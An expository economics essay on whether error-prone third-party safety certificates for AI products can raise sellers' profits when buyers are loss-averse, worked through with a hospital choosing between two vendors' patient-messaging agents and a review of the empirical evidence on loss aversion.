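# Loss-Averse Buyers and Noisy Safety Certification of AI Products

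## Certificates, errors and the question to be answered

In safety certification, an independent body examines a product and reports its findings to buyers who cannot examine the product themselves. Similar arrangements exist for medicines, bonds and food, and an early form exists for artificial intelligence, where outside auditors assess some of the leading developers' systems. Certifiers make mistakes, and economists have found markets where fewer mistakes are not better for everyone involved. Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, describe one in which sellers can earn more when certificates are sometimes wrong, provided that buyers are loss-averse, meaning that they feel a shortfall from what they expected more strongly than an equal gain. Their model concerns products in general. The question here is whether an error-prone safety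 certificate for an AI product could do better than an accurate one, in what respect, and for whom.

### What a certificate adds

Two vendors' AI agents for answering patients' messages at a hospital may do about equally well in a demonstration but differ in how often they give dangerous advice or reveal someone else's records. A purchasing manager who watches the demonstration learns almost nothing about these differences. More openness from the vendors would only partly help. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many safety-relevant details of the most capable systems are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so outsiders need someone with access to check on their behalf.

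NIST's *Certification*, an entry in the US standards agency's lexicon, defines the term as a procedure by which a third party, the certifier, gives written assurance that a product, process or service conforms to specific requirements. This assurance is weaker than a warranty. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, from a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces a note in the international standard on conformity assessment that the assurance does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee.

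Here, certification means a third party's finding about a product's quality or safety, which the seller pays for and may choose to disclose. Audit reports, ratings and badges all count. The seller's choice matters because a buyer who sees no certificate has to guess why. Assuming that sellers have this choice is realistic for AI, since Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

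### Reading a certificate, or the lack of one

Suppose the market holds 90 such agents, 60 of them safe and 30 unsafe. The share of safe developers, q, is then two thirds, the figure that Shapiro and Vu use in their own worked example. Accuracy, written α, is the probability that the certification result equals the product's true quality because the examination has worked. When it has not worked, the result is a random draw from the market's distribution of qualities, so that a product of either kind passes with probability q. This gives

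Pr(pass | safe) = α + (1 − α)q

Pr(pass | unsafe) = (1 − α)q

A safe product that fails is a false negative, and an unsafe product that passes is a false positive. With α at 0.8, and every developer applying, the 90 products come out like this:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Unsafe | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 30 | 90 |

At an accuracy of 80%, 8 results in 90 are wrong, rather than 18, because a random draw is often right.

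The purchasing manager now updates by Bayes' rule, which here means counting within the relevant column. Before any result, the chance that an agent is safe is 60 in 90, or 67%. It rises to 56 in 60, or 93%, after a pass and falls to 4 in 30, or 13%, after a fail.

Developers who fail will usually keep quiet about it, so the buyer sees only a missing certificate, and its meaning depends on who applied. If everybody applies and only the passes appear, a missing certificate is as bad as a published fail, and the chance that the agent is safe is 13%. If only the developers of safe agents apply, the 34 agents without a certificate are the 30 unsafe ones and the 4 safe ones that failed by bad luck, so the chance of safety is 4 in 34, about 12%. If half of the developers of each kind never apply, for reasons unconnected with safety, 60 agents lack a certificate and 32 of them are safe, so a missing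 certificate lowers the buyer's estimate only from 67% to 53%.

Suppose a safe agent is worth $3,000 a year to the hospital and an unsafe one $1,000, a safety gap (Δ) of $2,000. Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would pay for the product, given what the buyer knows. For a buyer who cares only about averages, it is $2,333 for an agent of unknown safety, $2,867 for one that has passed certification and $1,267 for one that has failed. With accurate certification, the last two figures would be $3,000 and $1,000, so errors narrow the difference between them from $2,000 to $1,600. A loss-averse buyer would pay less than these averages for any agent whose safety remains in doubt.

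### Noisy, biased and coarse certificates

Certification with random errors, as in this example, is called noisy. Shapiro and Vu illustrate this with badges on online marketplaces. An excellent Airbnb host can lose Superhost status over a single emergency cancellation, and a good eBay seller can lose a Top-Rated badge because couriers deliver late. Two equally good sellers can therefore look different for a while, for reasons that don't matter to buyers.

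A biased certifier errs in one direction. Suppose the 30 unsafe agents vary in how unsafe they are, and the certifier lowers the bar just enough to pass the 15 least unsafe because it wants repeat business. Now 75 agents pass, of which 60 (80%) are safe. Buyers can allow for the lowered bar if they know about it, but otherwise they will overpay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's and S&P wrongly gave AAA ratings to mortgage-backed securities, erring in favor of the issuers, who paid for the ratings. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the field, treats whether certifiers necessarily report unbiased and accurate information as one of three key theoretical issues.

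Coarse certification has few grades. Even an error-free pass/fail test gives the same grade to an agent that barely passes and to the best agent on the market.

Real certificates tend to combine a lowered bar, a coarse scale and noise, but these imperfections affect competition differently. A lowered bar and a coarse scale both treat equally safe products alike, so long as the certifier applies them consistently. Only noise gives equally safe products different results, and the argument that sellers can profit from errors depends on that difference. Evidence that lenient audits suit developers, or that simple badges sell well, therefore does not support the argument.

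In the model, a failed examination draws its result from the market's own distribution. The number of products that pass therefore equals the number of safe products, 60 in the example, and there are as many false positives as false negatives. Real examinations need not produce equal numbers of each. An auditor who looks for dangerous behaviour and sometimes misses it will produce mostly false positives.

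### How two sellers set prices

A certificate's value to a seller depends on the competition. The standard model of two firms competing on price is named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who set it out in 1883. The firms sell identical products with the same production cost, and buyers choose whichever is cheaper. At any price above cost, either firm can take the whole market by charging slightly less, so the only stable price is cost, and neither firm makes a profit. In practice, two sellers often do make a profit, but the model is a useful starting point.

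It also applies to products that buyers value differently. If buyers would pay $2,867 for the certified agent and $1,267 for the other, the vendor without a certificate cuts its price to zero, the lowest it can go because Shapiro and Vu's model assumes no production costs. (If production costs were positive, the values and prices here would be net of them.) The certified vendor can then charge $1,600 and still make the sale, but charging more would send the buyer to the free alternative. The seller whose product buyers value more earns the difference in willingness to pay, and the other seller earns nothing. When buyers would pay the same for both products, neither seller earns a profit, even if both agents are excellent and have flawless certificates.

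The rule also determines the buyer's surplus, which equals the value the buyer places on the runner-up. A hospital that pays $1,600 for an agent it values at $2,867 gains $1,267, the value it places on the agent it did not buy.

### Why more information can hurt

A theorem supports the presumption in favour of accuracy. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one source of evidence more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker using the first can attain any pattern of expected losses attainable with the second. This holds whenever the second source is a scrambled copy of the first, because someone with the first can scramble it privately and then act as if they had only the second (QuantEcon, *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*).

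A hospital with an accurate certificate could turn it into the noisy one described above by keeping the true result with probability 0.8 and otherwise replacing it with a random draw that comes up "pass" two times in three. The hospital would gain nothing by adding this noise, so accuracy cannot hurt it. If the price of an agent were fixed at $2,000, the hospital's average gain would be $333 with no certificate, $578 with a noisy certificate (α = 0.8), and $667 with an accurate one.

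Not every pair of certifiers can be ranked this way. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that with only two kinds of product, the comparison depends on the two kinds of error. A certifier with fewer false positives but more false negatives than its rival may suit some buyers and not others.

In Blackwell's theorem, losses depend only on the action taken and the true state of the world, but a loss-averse buyer's losses also depend on what the buyer expected, which changes with the certificate. In the version of loss aversion that Shapiro and Vu use, a lone buyer facing a fixed price still gains from accuracy, because a product of known quality cannot disappoint. Errors can therefore help anyone only through their effect on sellers.

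Sellers respond when certificates change what buyers know. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) makes the general point that all players react when one player's information changes, and their reactions can make a player prefer to have less information. According to *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020), more information can hurt everyone in some games.

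*Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing* (Roesler and Szentes, 2017) gives an example with a single seller and a buyer whose value for an object is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the buyer knows the value exactly, the seller's best price is 0.5, the buyer buys half the time, and the buyer's average gain is 0.125. A certain vaguer signal lowers the seller's best price to about 0.2. The buyer then always buys, sometimes at a loss, and gains about 0.3 on average, while the seller's profit falls from 0.25 to about 0.2. The buyer's gain more than doubles because the vaguer signal removes the seller's reason to set a high price that only the keenest customers would pay.

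Firms' and consumers' interests change when there are two sellers. *Consumer Information and the Limits to Competition* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2022) finds that the best information for firms exaggerates the differences between products, which relaxes price competition. The best information for consumers plays down those differences, even though some consumers then end up with the product they like less. Giving consumers no information yields zero profit and is nearly the best policy for consumers. These results do not carry over directly to a public safety certificate, because the consumers in the model have private tastes and each receives a private signal.

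The two hospital vendors show a similar effect, though. Shapiro and Vu do not make this calculation, but it follows from their pricing rule if we leave out fees and assume that buyers care only about averages. With no certification, both agents look the same, so the price falls to zero and the hospital gets $2,333 of value for free. With accurate certification of every agent, the hospital keeps $3,000 when both agents are safe, which happens four times in nine, and $1,000 otherwise, for an average of $1,889. Accurate certification therefore leaves the hospital $444 worse off on average, even though it now buys a safe agent whenever there is one.

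This depends heavily on the unsafe agent being worth having. The ordinary case for accuracy gets stronger as the unsafe product gets worse. If the unsafe agent were worth minus $3,000 instead of plus $1,000, as might be right for software that can harm patients, the hospital would average $1,000 without certification and $1,333 with it.

### Three meanings of "outperform"

To ask whether a noisy certificate outperforms an accurate one is to ask at least three things, and the answers can differ.

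It may mean that sellers earn higher profits. Shapiro and Vu ask whether it does, a question that matters to anyone wondering which certifiers an industry will support.

It may mean that the certificate produces a higher return to safety, which is the extra expected profit of a safe developer over an unsafe one, before the cost of making the product safe. Shapiro and Vu take quality as given, so their result does not settle this. Profits can rise while the return to safety falls. Suppose safe developers earn $500 and unsafe ones $100, and a change in certification raises these to $600 and $300. All developers earn more, but the return to safety drops from $400 to $300. Chance can also weaken incentives more directly. Hui, Jin and Liu note in *Designing Quality Certificates*, a study of eBay's seller badges, that tying a certificate to outcomes such as customer ratings may discourage effort,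 because those outcomes depend partly on luck.

If the goal is better outcomes for buyers and third parties, it is not clear that certification should exist at all. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that it can reduce overall welfare when it is costly, or when it is free but quite imperfect, because it lowers the average quality of uncertified goods and can push some good producers out. In Shapiro and Vu's laboratory markets, sellers generally earned more under noisy certification than under accurate certification, while buyers earned less.

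Third parties need separate treatment from buyers because their losses need not affect what anyone is willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues say the risks an audit should cover include errors that harm outsiders and deliberate misuse, for instance in cyberattacks. If one of the two vendors' agents is safe, the other is not, and both go through certification, accurate results lead every hospital to buy the safe one. At an accuracy of 0.8, and with hospitals splitting evenly when the results tie, the unsafe agent gets 10% of the sales, compared with half without certification. Patients whose records leak as a result of those sales are worse off even if the hospital received a discount.

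## How expectations enter a buyer's willingness to pay

A loss-averse hospital is willing to pay less than the average, and how much less depends on what counts as a loss. If the hospital's AI agent turns out to be unsafe, the hospital could compare that outcome with having no agent, with having a safe one, or with something in between. Economists call the level that separates gains from losses the reference point. Shapiro and Vu's result is quite sensitive to where the reference point lies and when it moves.

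### From the status quo to expectations

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky included loss aversion in their 1979 prospect theory. In that theory, people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point. They become less sensitive to changes as that distance grows, so going from losing $10 to losing $20 matters more to them than going from losing $1,010 to losing $1,020. Researchers applying the theory usually take the status quo as the reference point.

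Loss aversion helps explain why people are cautious about small sums. The traditional explanation, that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, does not work for such sums. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), consider someone with $1 million in lifetime wealth who refuses an even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550, as most people do. Under a standard version of the traditional explanation, this person would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $100 trillion. Ordinary risk aversion has a similar problem in Shapiro and Vu's example. It can make noisy certification profitable, but only if buyers are so cautious that they value an even chance of $5,000 or $10,000 at $5,000.87.

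The status quo is an awkward reference point for a purchase, because a disappointing agent does not count as a loss for a hospital that had none before. In the disappointment theories of Bell (1985), Loomes and Sugden (1986) and Gul (1991), people compare the outcome of a gamble with a single number that summarizes the gamble. That number is the average outcome for Bell and for Loomes and Sugden, while for Gul it is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount the person would value as much as the gamble.

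*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) takes the reference point to be everything the person recently thought might happen, weighted by probability. Someone who expected either $0 or $100 and receives $50 feels a gain relative to $0 and a loss relative to $100. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, whatever the previous salary was. A hospital that pays the price it expected to pay does not count that planned spending as a loss.

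The choice of reference point can reverse a prediction. Suppose someone can pay $55 to insure against an even chance of having to pay $100. If the reference point is the status quo, both options are losses, and diminishing sensitivity leads the person to gamble. But if the person had already planned to pay the $55, going without insurance means an even chance of losing $45 or gaining $55. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that if losses count double, this person strongly dislikes the gamble and buys the insurance.

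### What a doubtful product is worth

Shapiro and Vu use the average quality that the buyer expects as the reference point, mainly because it is simple. A buyer who pays a price p for a product of quality v gets

v − p + b·min(v − E[v], 0)

Here E[v] is the expected quality. The last term is zero if the product is at least as good as expected, and otherwise it is the shortfall multiplied by the loss-aversion coefficient, b.

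Let x be the probability that the product is safe, given everything the buyer knows, including any certificate. An unsafe product is worth v_L and a safe one v_L + Δ, so the buyer expects v_L + xΔ. A safe product never disappoints. An unsafe one, which the buyer gets with probability 1 − x, falls short by xΔ. The average shortfall is therefore x(1 − x)Δ, and willingness to pay is

v_L + xΔ − b·x(1 − x)Δ

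The last term is a penalty for uncertainty, which is zero when the buyer is certain either way and largest at x = 1/2, where it equals bΔ/4. With the hospital's figures (v_L = $1,000 and Δ = $2,000), willingness to pay is as follows.

| What the hospital knows | Chance of safety | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly unsafe | 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Failed noisy certification | 13% | $1,267 | $1,036 | $804 |
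| One chance in four | 25% | $1,500 | $1,125 | $750 |
| Even chance | 50% | $2,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| No certification in the market | 67% | $2,333 | $1,889 | $1,444 |
| Passed noisy certification | 93% | $2,867 | $2,742 | $2,618 |
| Certainly safe | 100% | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

When b = 1, the formula reduces to v_L + x²Δ, so the hospital behaves as if a 2/3 chance of safety were a 4/9 chance.

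Loss aversion lowers a buyer's willingness to pay only when the buyer is unsure whether the product is safe. A hospital that knows its agent is unsafe will pay $1,000 however loss-averse it is, because it never expected anything better. At b = 1, the remaining doubt lowers willingness to pay by $231 after a fail and by $124 after a pass. The difference in willingness to pay between a pass and a fail is therefore $1,707, rather than the $1,600 in the earlier example, and Shapiro and Vu's profit result relies on this increase.

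The utility function includes a penalty for bad surprises but no reward for good ones. Adding a reward would not change the form of the answer, because gains and losses around an average are equal on average. Suppose the buyer gives each unit of gain a weight η and each unit of loss a weight ηλ. In Kőszegi and Rabin's notation, η is the importance of gains and losses relative to the product's ordinary value, and λ is how many times more a loss weighs than a gain. The average gain and the average loss are both x(1 − x)Δ, so the net penalty is η(λ − 1)x(1 − x)Δ, which is the earlier formula with b = η(λ − 1). Taking η = 1 and λ = 2 gives b = 1, the value in Shapiro and Vu's worked example.

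With two kinds of product, the penalty is also the same whether the buyer compares the product with the average or, as Kőszegi and Rabin propose, with each possibility in turn. Under the second approach, the buyer gets a safe product and compares it with an unsafe one with probability x(1 − x), for a gain of Δ. The opposite comparison is equally likely and produces a loss of Δ, so the net penalty is again η(λ − 1)x(1 − x)Δ. The two approaches give different penalties when there are more quality levels. If quality is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, the average shortfall is 1/3 when measured from the mean but 4/9 when measured across every pair of possibilities, which makes the penalty one third larger. Modeling a rating with several safety grades would therefore require choosing between the two approaches.

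### When doubt is worse than certain danger

In the b = 2 column, the hospital would pay $1,000 for an agent that is certainly unsafe but only $750 for one with a 25% chance of being safe. The vendor of the second agent could therefore raise its price by proving that the agent was unsafe. The same is true whenever b is above 1 and the chance of safety is above zero but below 1 − 1/b, which is one half at b = 2.

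Kőszegi and Rabin derive the same anomaly and partly defend it, arguing that a little hope makes the bad outcome more painful, so a person may prefer to have none. They cite Frederick and Loewenstein's suggestion that a small chance of release may leave a prisoner worse off, and experiments by Gneezy, List and Wu in which people valued some risky prospects less than the worst outcome those prospects could produce. They also caution that diminishing sensitivity weakens the effect as the stakes rise, and that people may not foresee how much their raised hopes will hurt them later.

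It is harder to believe that a hospital's purchasing department would prefer an agent known to be unsafe to a doubtful one, because it could buy the doubtful agent and take the same precautions. Results that require b to be above 1, which implies this preference, therefore deserve less trust than results that do not. In Shapiro and Vu's model with two kinds of product, a small amount of noise raises sellers' profits only if b exceeds 1/q − 1, where q is the share of safe developers. If two thirds of developers are safe, the threshold is 0.5, well below 1. If fewer than half are safe, the threshold is above 1, so sellers profit from noise only if buyers prefer known danger to doubt. Their result for many quality levels requires b to be "sufficiently large" but sets no upper limit on how large, so the required value could be above or below 1.

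### When expectations change

The formula assumes that the buyer reads the certificate and fully adjusts to it before finding out how the product performs. This may not hold, because Kőszegi and Rabin base the reference point on beliefs from the recent past, so feelings can lag behind current beliefs. Someone who has long expected $100 and learns five minutes in advance that it will not arrive still feels the loss five minutes later.

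In their later paper, they distinguish choices by how long people wait for the outcome. If the wait is long, as with most insurance, people have time to get used to their choice, so it sets their reference point. Shapiro and Vu's formula applies to this case. If the outcome follows quickly, earlier expectations still set the reference point. The anomaly above then disappears, because someone with a fixed reference point never picks an option that is worse in every respect.

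How buyers form expectations also matters for noisy certification. Suppose the hospital expects the market average of $2,333 whatever the certificate shows, so an unsafe agent always falls short by $1,333. With b = 1, the hospital would pay $2,778 for an agent that passed and $111 for one that failed, a difference of $2,667. Under accurate certification, the difference would be $3,333. Noise reduces the difference by a fifth, the same proportion as for buyers with no loss aversion, for whom it falls from $2,000 to $1,600. In this case, loss aversion increases every difference by the same factor, so it does not offset the damage from noise.

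Shapiro and Vu do not consider this case, but their theorem for risk-neutral buyers then implies that accurate certification is more profitable, at least if the hospital has to buy one of the two agents. So their argument for noisy certification holds only if buyers have already lowered their expectations by the time a doubtful product disappoints them. A hospital on a yearly contract may well have done so, since most failures would come to light months after it read the certificate, but a consumer who tries an AI agent minutes after seeing its badge may not have lowered theirs yet.

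Some evidence suggests that old expectations linger. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study of the game show *Deal or No Deal*, in which contestants hold a case with an unknown prize and a banker offers to buy it. Contestants turn down better offers after a few rounds of bad news, as if they were still comparing the offers with the prize they had hoped for.

Buyers may also react to the certificate itself. Duraj (2018), in *Mechanism Design with News Utility*, separates a surprise effect, which people feel when news changes their expectations, from a realization effect, which they feel when the outcome arrives. For example, a purchasing manager who had been counting on buying from one vendor would feel a loss if its product failed certification, even before she spent anything. Shapiro and Vu include only the realization effect.

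Their shortfall term is also linear, a common simplification that leaves out diminishing sensitivity. *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (Duraj and He, 2019) shows that, when sensitivity diminishes, several small pieces of bad news hurt more than the same bad news all at once. An unsafe agent whose faults emerged one by one could then disappoint a hospital more than one whose faults emerged together, though the formula above would give both the same price.

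### How loss-averse people are

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of the evidence, covers 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. The mean is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102, so on average a loss weighs about twice as much as an equal gain.

Most experiments measure how much people must stand to gain, relative to what they could lose, before they accept an even chance of either. That ratio already includes the ordinary value of the money, so it is not λ in Kőszegi and Rabin's sense, and 1.955 cannot simply be put into the formula as λ, with η = 1, to get b = 0.955. In Shapiro and Vu's utility function, a unit above the reference point counts as 1 and a unit below it as 1 + b, so b is the measured ratio minus 1. If gains carry extra weight as well, the measured ratio is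 (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η), and b is larger by a factor of 1 + η, which is 2 when η = 1. Kőszegi and Rabin make the same point in a footnote, where they note that a measured ratio of two to one is already enough to produce the anomaly.

Brown, Imai and colleagues' 2021 working paper, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, also reports the median estimate and two earlier surveys with lower averages. One, by Neumann and Böckenholt, covers consumers' choices between brands. The other, by Walasek and co-authors, reanalyses the raw data from 19 sets of lottery choices. The figures below are converted into b.

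| Evidence | Measured ratio | b if only shortfalls count | b if gains count too (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 607 estimates | 1.955 | 0.96 | 1.91 |
| Median estimate | 1.69 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| Brand choice | 1.49 to 1.73 | 0.49 to 0.73 | 0.98 to 1.46 |
| Reanalysed lotteries | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

A value of b = 1 is therefore plausible, but the evidence does not determine b precisely. Depending on the row and column, b could be too small for noise to help sellers in the two-thirds example, or large enough that the formula stops giving sensible results for buyers.

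Most of this evidence comes from gambles for money. In the working paper, Brown and colleagues count 154 studies out of 185 that used money as the reward and only 8 that used consumer goods. About three quarters of the estimates use zero as the reference point, and 3.4% use expectations. The theory of certification needs a measure of how much buyers mind when a product is worse than they expected, but few of these studies measured anything like it. Selective publication may have raised the average a little. Estimates in unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower, although the difference was not statistically significant.

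*Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2025) poses a more serious challenge. It reports surveys of representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in all, with real money at stake. One question offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. A loss-averse person should refuse, and so should anyone who wants to maximise average winnings, because the gamble loses $1 on average. In the general population, 60% accepted, compared with 28% of undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists who had tried to predict the results expected 31% of the students and 30% of the general population to accept.

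The same people were cautious when they could not lose. Only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, which suggests that a general taste for gambling does not explain their answers to the single question. Chapman and colleagues also used a method that chooses each question based on a person's earlier answers. It classified between 47% and 57% of the public as loss-tolerant, meaning that they give losses less weight than gains, compared with between 16% and 32% of the student samples.

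The use of student samples cannot fully explain why earlier studies found so much more loss aversion. Students made up about half of the samples in Brown and colleagues' survey, but the samples from the general population gave somewhat higher estimates. The questions probably matter too. Chapman and colleagues cite work by Yechiam and others showing that experiments can inflate estimates of loss aversion by offering a wider range of gains than of losses, or by confusing loss aversion with a preference for leaving things as they are. One well-known survey of the general population gave participants 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average, so they had no chance to show much tolerance of losses.

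A loss-tolerant buyer has a negative b and would pay more than the average for a doubtful product. Shapiro and Vu assume that b is zero or positive and the same for every buyer. This assumption seems to fit buyers of a mass-market AI product poorly. It may fit professional buyers better, since loss aversion was more common among people who scored high on cognitive ability, and only 31% of college-educated respondents under 35 were loss-tolerant. A later section considers whether people who buy AI systems for organisations behave this way at work.

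Organisations also face many risks at once, which should reduce their loss aversion because one more possible disappointment matters little among so many. Kőszegi and Rabin calculate that someone with a particular set of preferences would pay $71 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $100 if they faced no other risks. The same person would pay $28.50 if they also faced an unavoidable risk of up to $100 either way, and $1.84 if that risk were up to $1,000. By this logic, a hospital with dozens of uncertain contracts would want only a very small discount for doubt about a single agent, unless it judged each product's quality in isolation, as Shapiro and Vu's buyers do.

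### Whether expectations set the reference point

The best-known evidence that loss-averse people measure losses from what they expected, rather than from some other reference point, is an experiment by Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*. Participants did a tedious task for as long as they liked. Afterwards they received, at random, either what they had earned or a fixed sum that they knew in advance. The sum was 3 euros for some and 7 euros for others, according to a blog outline of the paper, *Abeler et al. (2011) on Reference Points and Effort Provision* (2015). The size of the sum did not change what an extra minute of work would pay. But participants with the 7-euro sum could avoid disappointment by stopping when they had earned exactly 7 euros, because they would then get the same amount either way. As the theory predicts, people with the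 higher fixed sum worked longer and earned more.

A later experiment on effort, published in 2017, makes this look less solid. It varied expectations and found that effort did not move steadily in one direction as expectations rose, although the theory requires it to.

Tests with goods rather than effort have mostly gone against the theory. Many of them concern the endowment effect, people's tendency to hold on to an object they have just been given. If expectations set the reference point, people should hold on to a mug because they expect to keep it. *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?* describes experiments in which a mug and a pen differed only in how likely people were to end up owning them. Expectations alone reproduced none of the effect. A later version, Heffetz and List's *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?*, reports that merely assigning a good to someone can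 affect choices, which points to something other than expectations. A theoretically equivalent experiment by Ericson and Fuster had given a conflicting result.

*Randomizing Endowments* (2014) reports a more direct test. The experimenters told people they might have to exchange what they owned, and varied the probability of a forced exchange. Someone who expects to lose an object should be less attached to it and more willing to trade, but the results uniformly rejected this prediction.

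The endowment effect may not be evidence of loss aversion. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, attribute people's reluctance to trade to the experimental procedures. The research blog Data Colada describes another explanation, by Weaver and Frederick, in which buyers and sellers both respond to what they think the market price is. In Weaver and Frederick's experiments, the gap between buying and selling prices disappeared when people valued a mug at what they believed it cost in the shops.

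These failures are evidence against the general claim that expectations explain people's attachment to objects. They are less directly relevant to certification, where a buyer receives a product and finds it worse than the certificate suggested, because none of these experiments put people in that position. The reference point in Shapiro and Vu's model therefore remains a reasonable guess with mixed indirect support.

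## How certification errors change competition between two sellers

A loss-averse hospital pays less for an agent whose safety is in doubt. That costs the agent's vendor money but helps a certified competitor, because under price competition a vendor earns only the amount by which buyers prefer its product to the alternative. Certification errors create this doubt and also deprive some safe agents of certificates, so it isn't obvious whether sellers gain or lose overall. Shapiro and Vu work out the answer for two sellers.

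### The order of moves

Each vendor first learns whether its own agent is safe, but the other vendor and the hospitals do not. Everyone knows the share of safe developers, q, and the accuracy of certification, α. Each vendor then decides whether to pay the certification fee, c. A vendor that pays sees the result and chooses whether to publish it. Once each vendor has seen what the other published, both set prices at the same time. Each hospital then compares the prices and published results and buys one agent.

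Vendors set prices after the certification results are known, so a vendor with the only certificate can charge more for its product, but has to cut its price if its rival's result is equally good. *Profitability of Noisy Certification in the Presence of Loss Averse Buyers* (Huh, Shapiro and Ham, 2023) models a single seller, whose profit depends on how much buyers will pay rather than on a difference between two products.

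Shapiro and Vu look for an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no developer or hospital would want to change alone, with hospitals drawing correct conclusions from what developers do. In their worked example, only safe developers apply, unlike in the earlier table of 90 agents, where every developer applied. They publish only passes. The fee has to be high enough to keep unsafe developers away, as the next section explains. Because no unsafe developer takes the test, a pass proves that an agent is safe, and the only errors are false negatives.

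### Broken ties and blurred results

The example uses the hospital's figures, in which an unsafe agent is worth $1,000, a safe one is worth $3,000, q is 2/3 and b is 1. If certification is accurate, an agent without a certificate is unsafe. A vendor makes a profit only if its own agent is safe and its rival's is not, which happens with probability 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.222. It then earns the full $2,000 difference, so its average profit before fees is $444.

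Now suppose α is only 0.5. A safe agent passes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 5/6. Out of 90 agents, 60 are safe, and 50 of those are certified. The 40 uncertified agents are 10 safe ones that failed and 30 unsafe ones whose developers never applied, so an uncertified agent has a 25% chance of being safe. A vendor holds the only certificate with probability 50/90 × 40/90, or 0.247, which is higher than before.

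An agent with a 25% chance of being safe is worth $1,125 to a hospital with b = 1, so a seller earns $1,875 when only its agent is certified. Average profit is 0.247 × $1,875, or $463, slightly more than under accurate certification. Splitting the markets by the two agents' true quality shows where the extra profit comes from.

| The two agents | How often | Joint profit, accurate | Joint profit, α = 0.5 |
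|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 44% | $0 | $521 |
| One safe, one unsafe | 44% | $2,000 | $1,563 |
| Both unsafe | 11% | $0 | $0 |
| Average | | $889 | $926 |

When both agents are safe and certification is accurate, both pass and competition drives the price to zero. With noisy certification, there is a 28% chance that one passes and the other fails. The vendor with the certificate then charges $1,875 for an agent no better than the other, which is free. This is the differentiation effect, in which noise softens price competition by giving equally good products different results.

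When only one agent is safe, certification errors reduce its developer's earnings. One time in six, the safe agent fails the test, so neither agent has a certificate and the price is zero. The other five times, the developer earns $1,875 instead of $2,000, because the rival's missing certificate no longer proves that the rival's agent is unsafe. This drop reflects the blurring effect, in which noise makes test results less informative, so buyers see less difference between the agents and the gap in what they will pay for them narrows.

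Loss aversion weakens the blurring effect. A hospital with b = 0 would pay $1,500 for the uncertified agent, leaving a gap of only $1,500. The hospital with b = 1 subtracts another $375 for the risk of disappointment, which it has no reason to do under accurate certification. With b = 0, each seller's average profit would fall from $444 to $370.

Noise raises sellers' profit before fees by at most about 5%, when α is near 0.66, and the gain disappears when α falls to 0.25. The percentage gain is larger after fees because noise doesn't change the average fee. Safe developers pay whatever the result, so at the $500 fee in Shapiro and Vu's illustration, a seller pays $333 on average with or without noise. At α = 0.5, noise raises profit after fees from $111 to $130, or 17%.

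### How loss-averse buyers must be

The algebra in Shapiro and Vu's proof reduces to a simple rule. To get a seller's profit before fees under noisy certification, take the profit under accurate certification and multiply it by

(chance that a safe agent passes) × (1 + b × chance that an uncertified agent is safe)

In the example this is 5/6 × 1.25, or about 1.04. If b is zero, the second factor is 1, and noise reduces profit in proportion to the share of safe agents that fail. Noise raises profit only if b is large enough to offset those lost certificates.

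Writing out both factors and rearranging gives the exact condition, Shapiro and Vu's Proposition 2. If only safe developers apply in both cases, noisy certification is more profitable than accurate certification if and only if

q(b + 1) > 1/(1 − (1 − q)(1 − α))

The fee does not appear because sellers pay the same amount with and without noise. The safety gap does not appear because it multiplies profits equally in both cases. Solving for b gives the minimum buyer loss aversion at which sellers gain from noise.

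| Share of safe developers | Noise close to zero | α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The result requires less loss aversion when more sellers have safe products. Most pairs of sellers then tie under accurate certification, which leaves more ties for certification errors to break. The gain from a certifier that sometimes fails safe products is also largest when nearly all sellers have safe products, at least in percentage terms. With nine safe sellers in ten, b = 1 and α = 0.5, a seller's average profit before fees rises from $180 to $224, or 24%.

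The results at the other end of the table are less convincing. When half of the developers or fewer are safe, b has to exceed 1, and buyers with b above 1 may prefer an agent they know is unsafe to one whose safety is uncertain. At b = 2, the vendor with the only certificate in the example could charge $2,250 more than its rival, although a safe agent is worth only $2,000 more than an unsafe one. Sellers gain 25% under the multiplying rule in this case, but the gain depends on that implausible preference.

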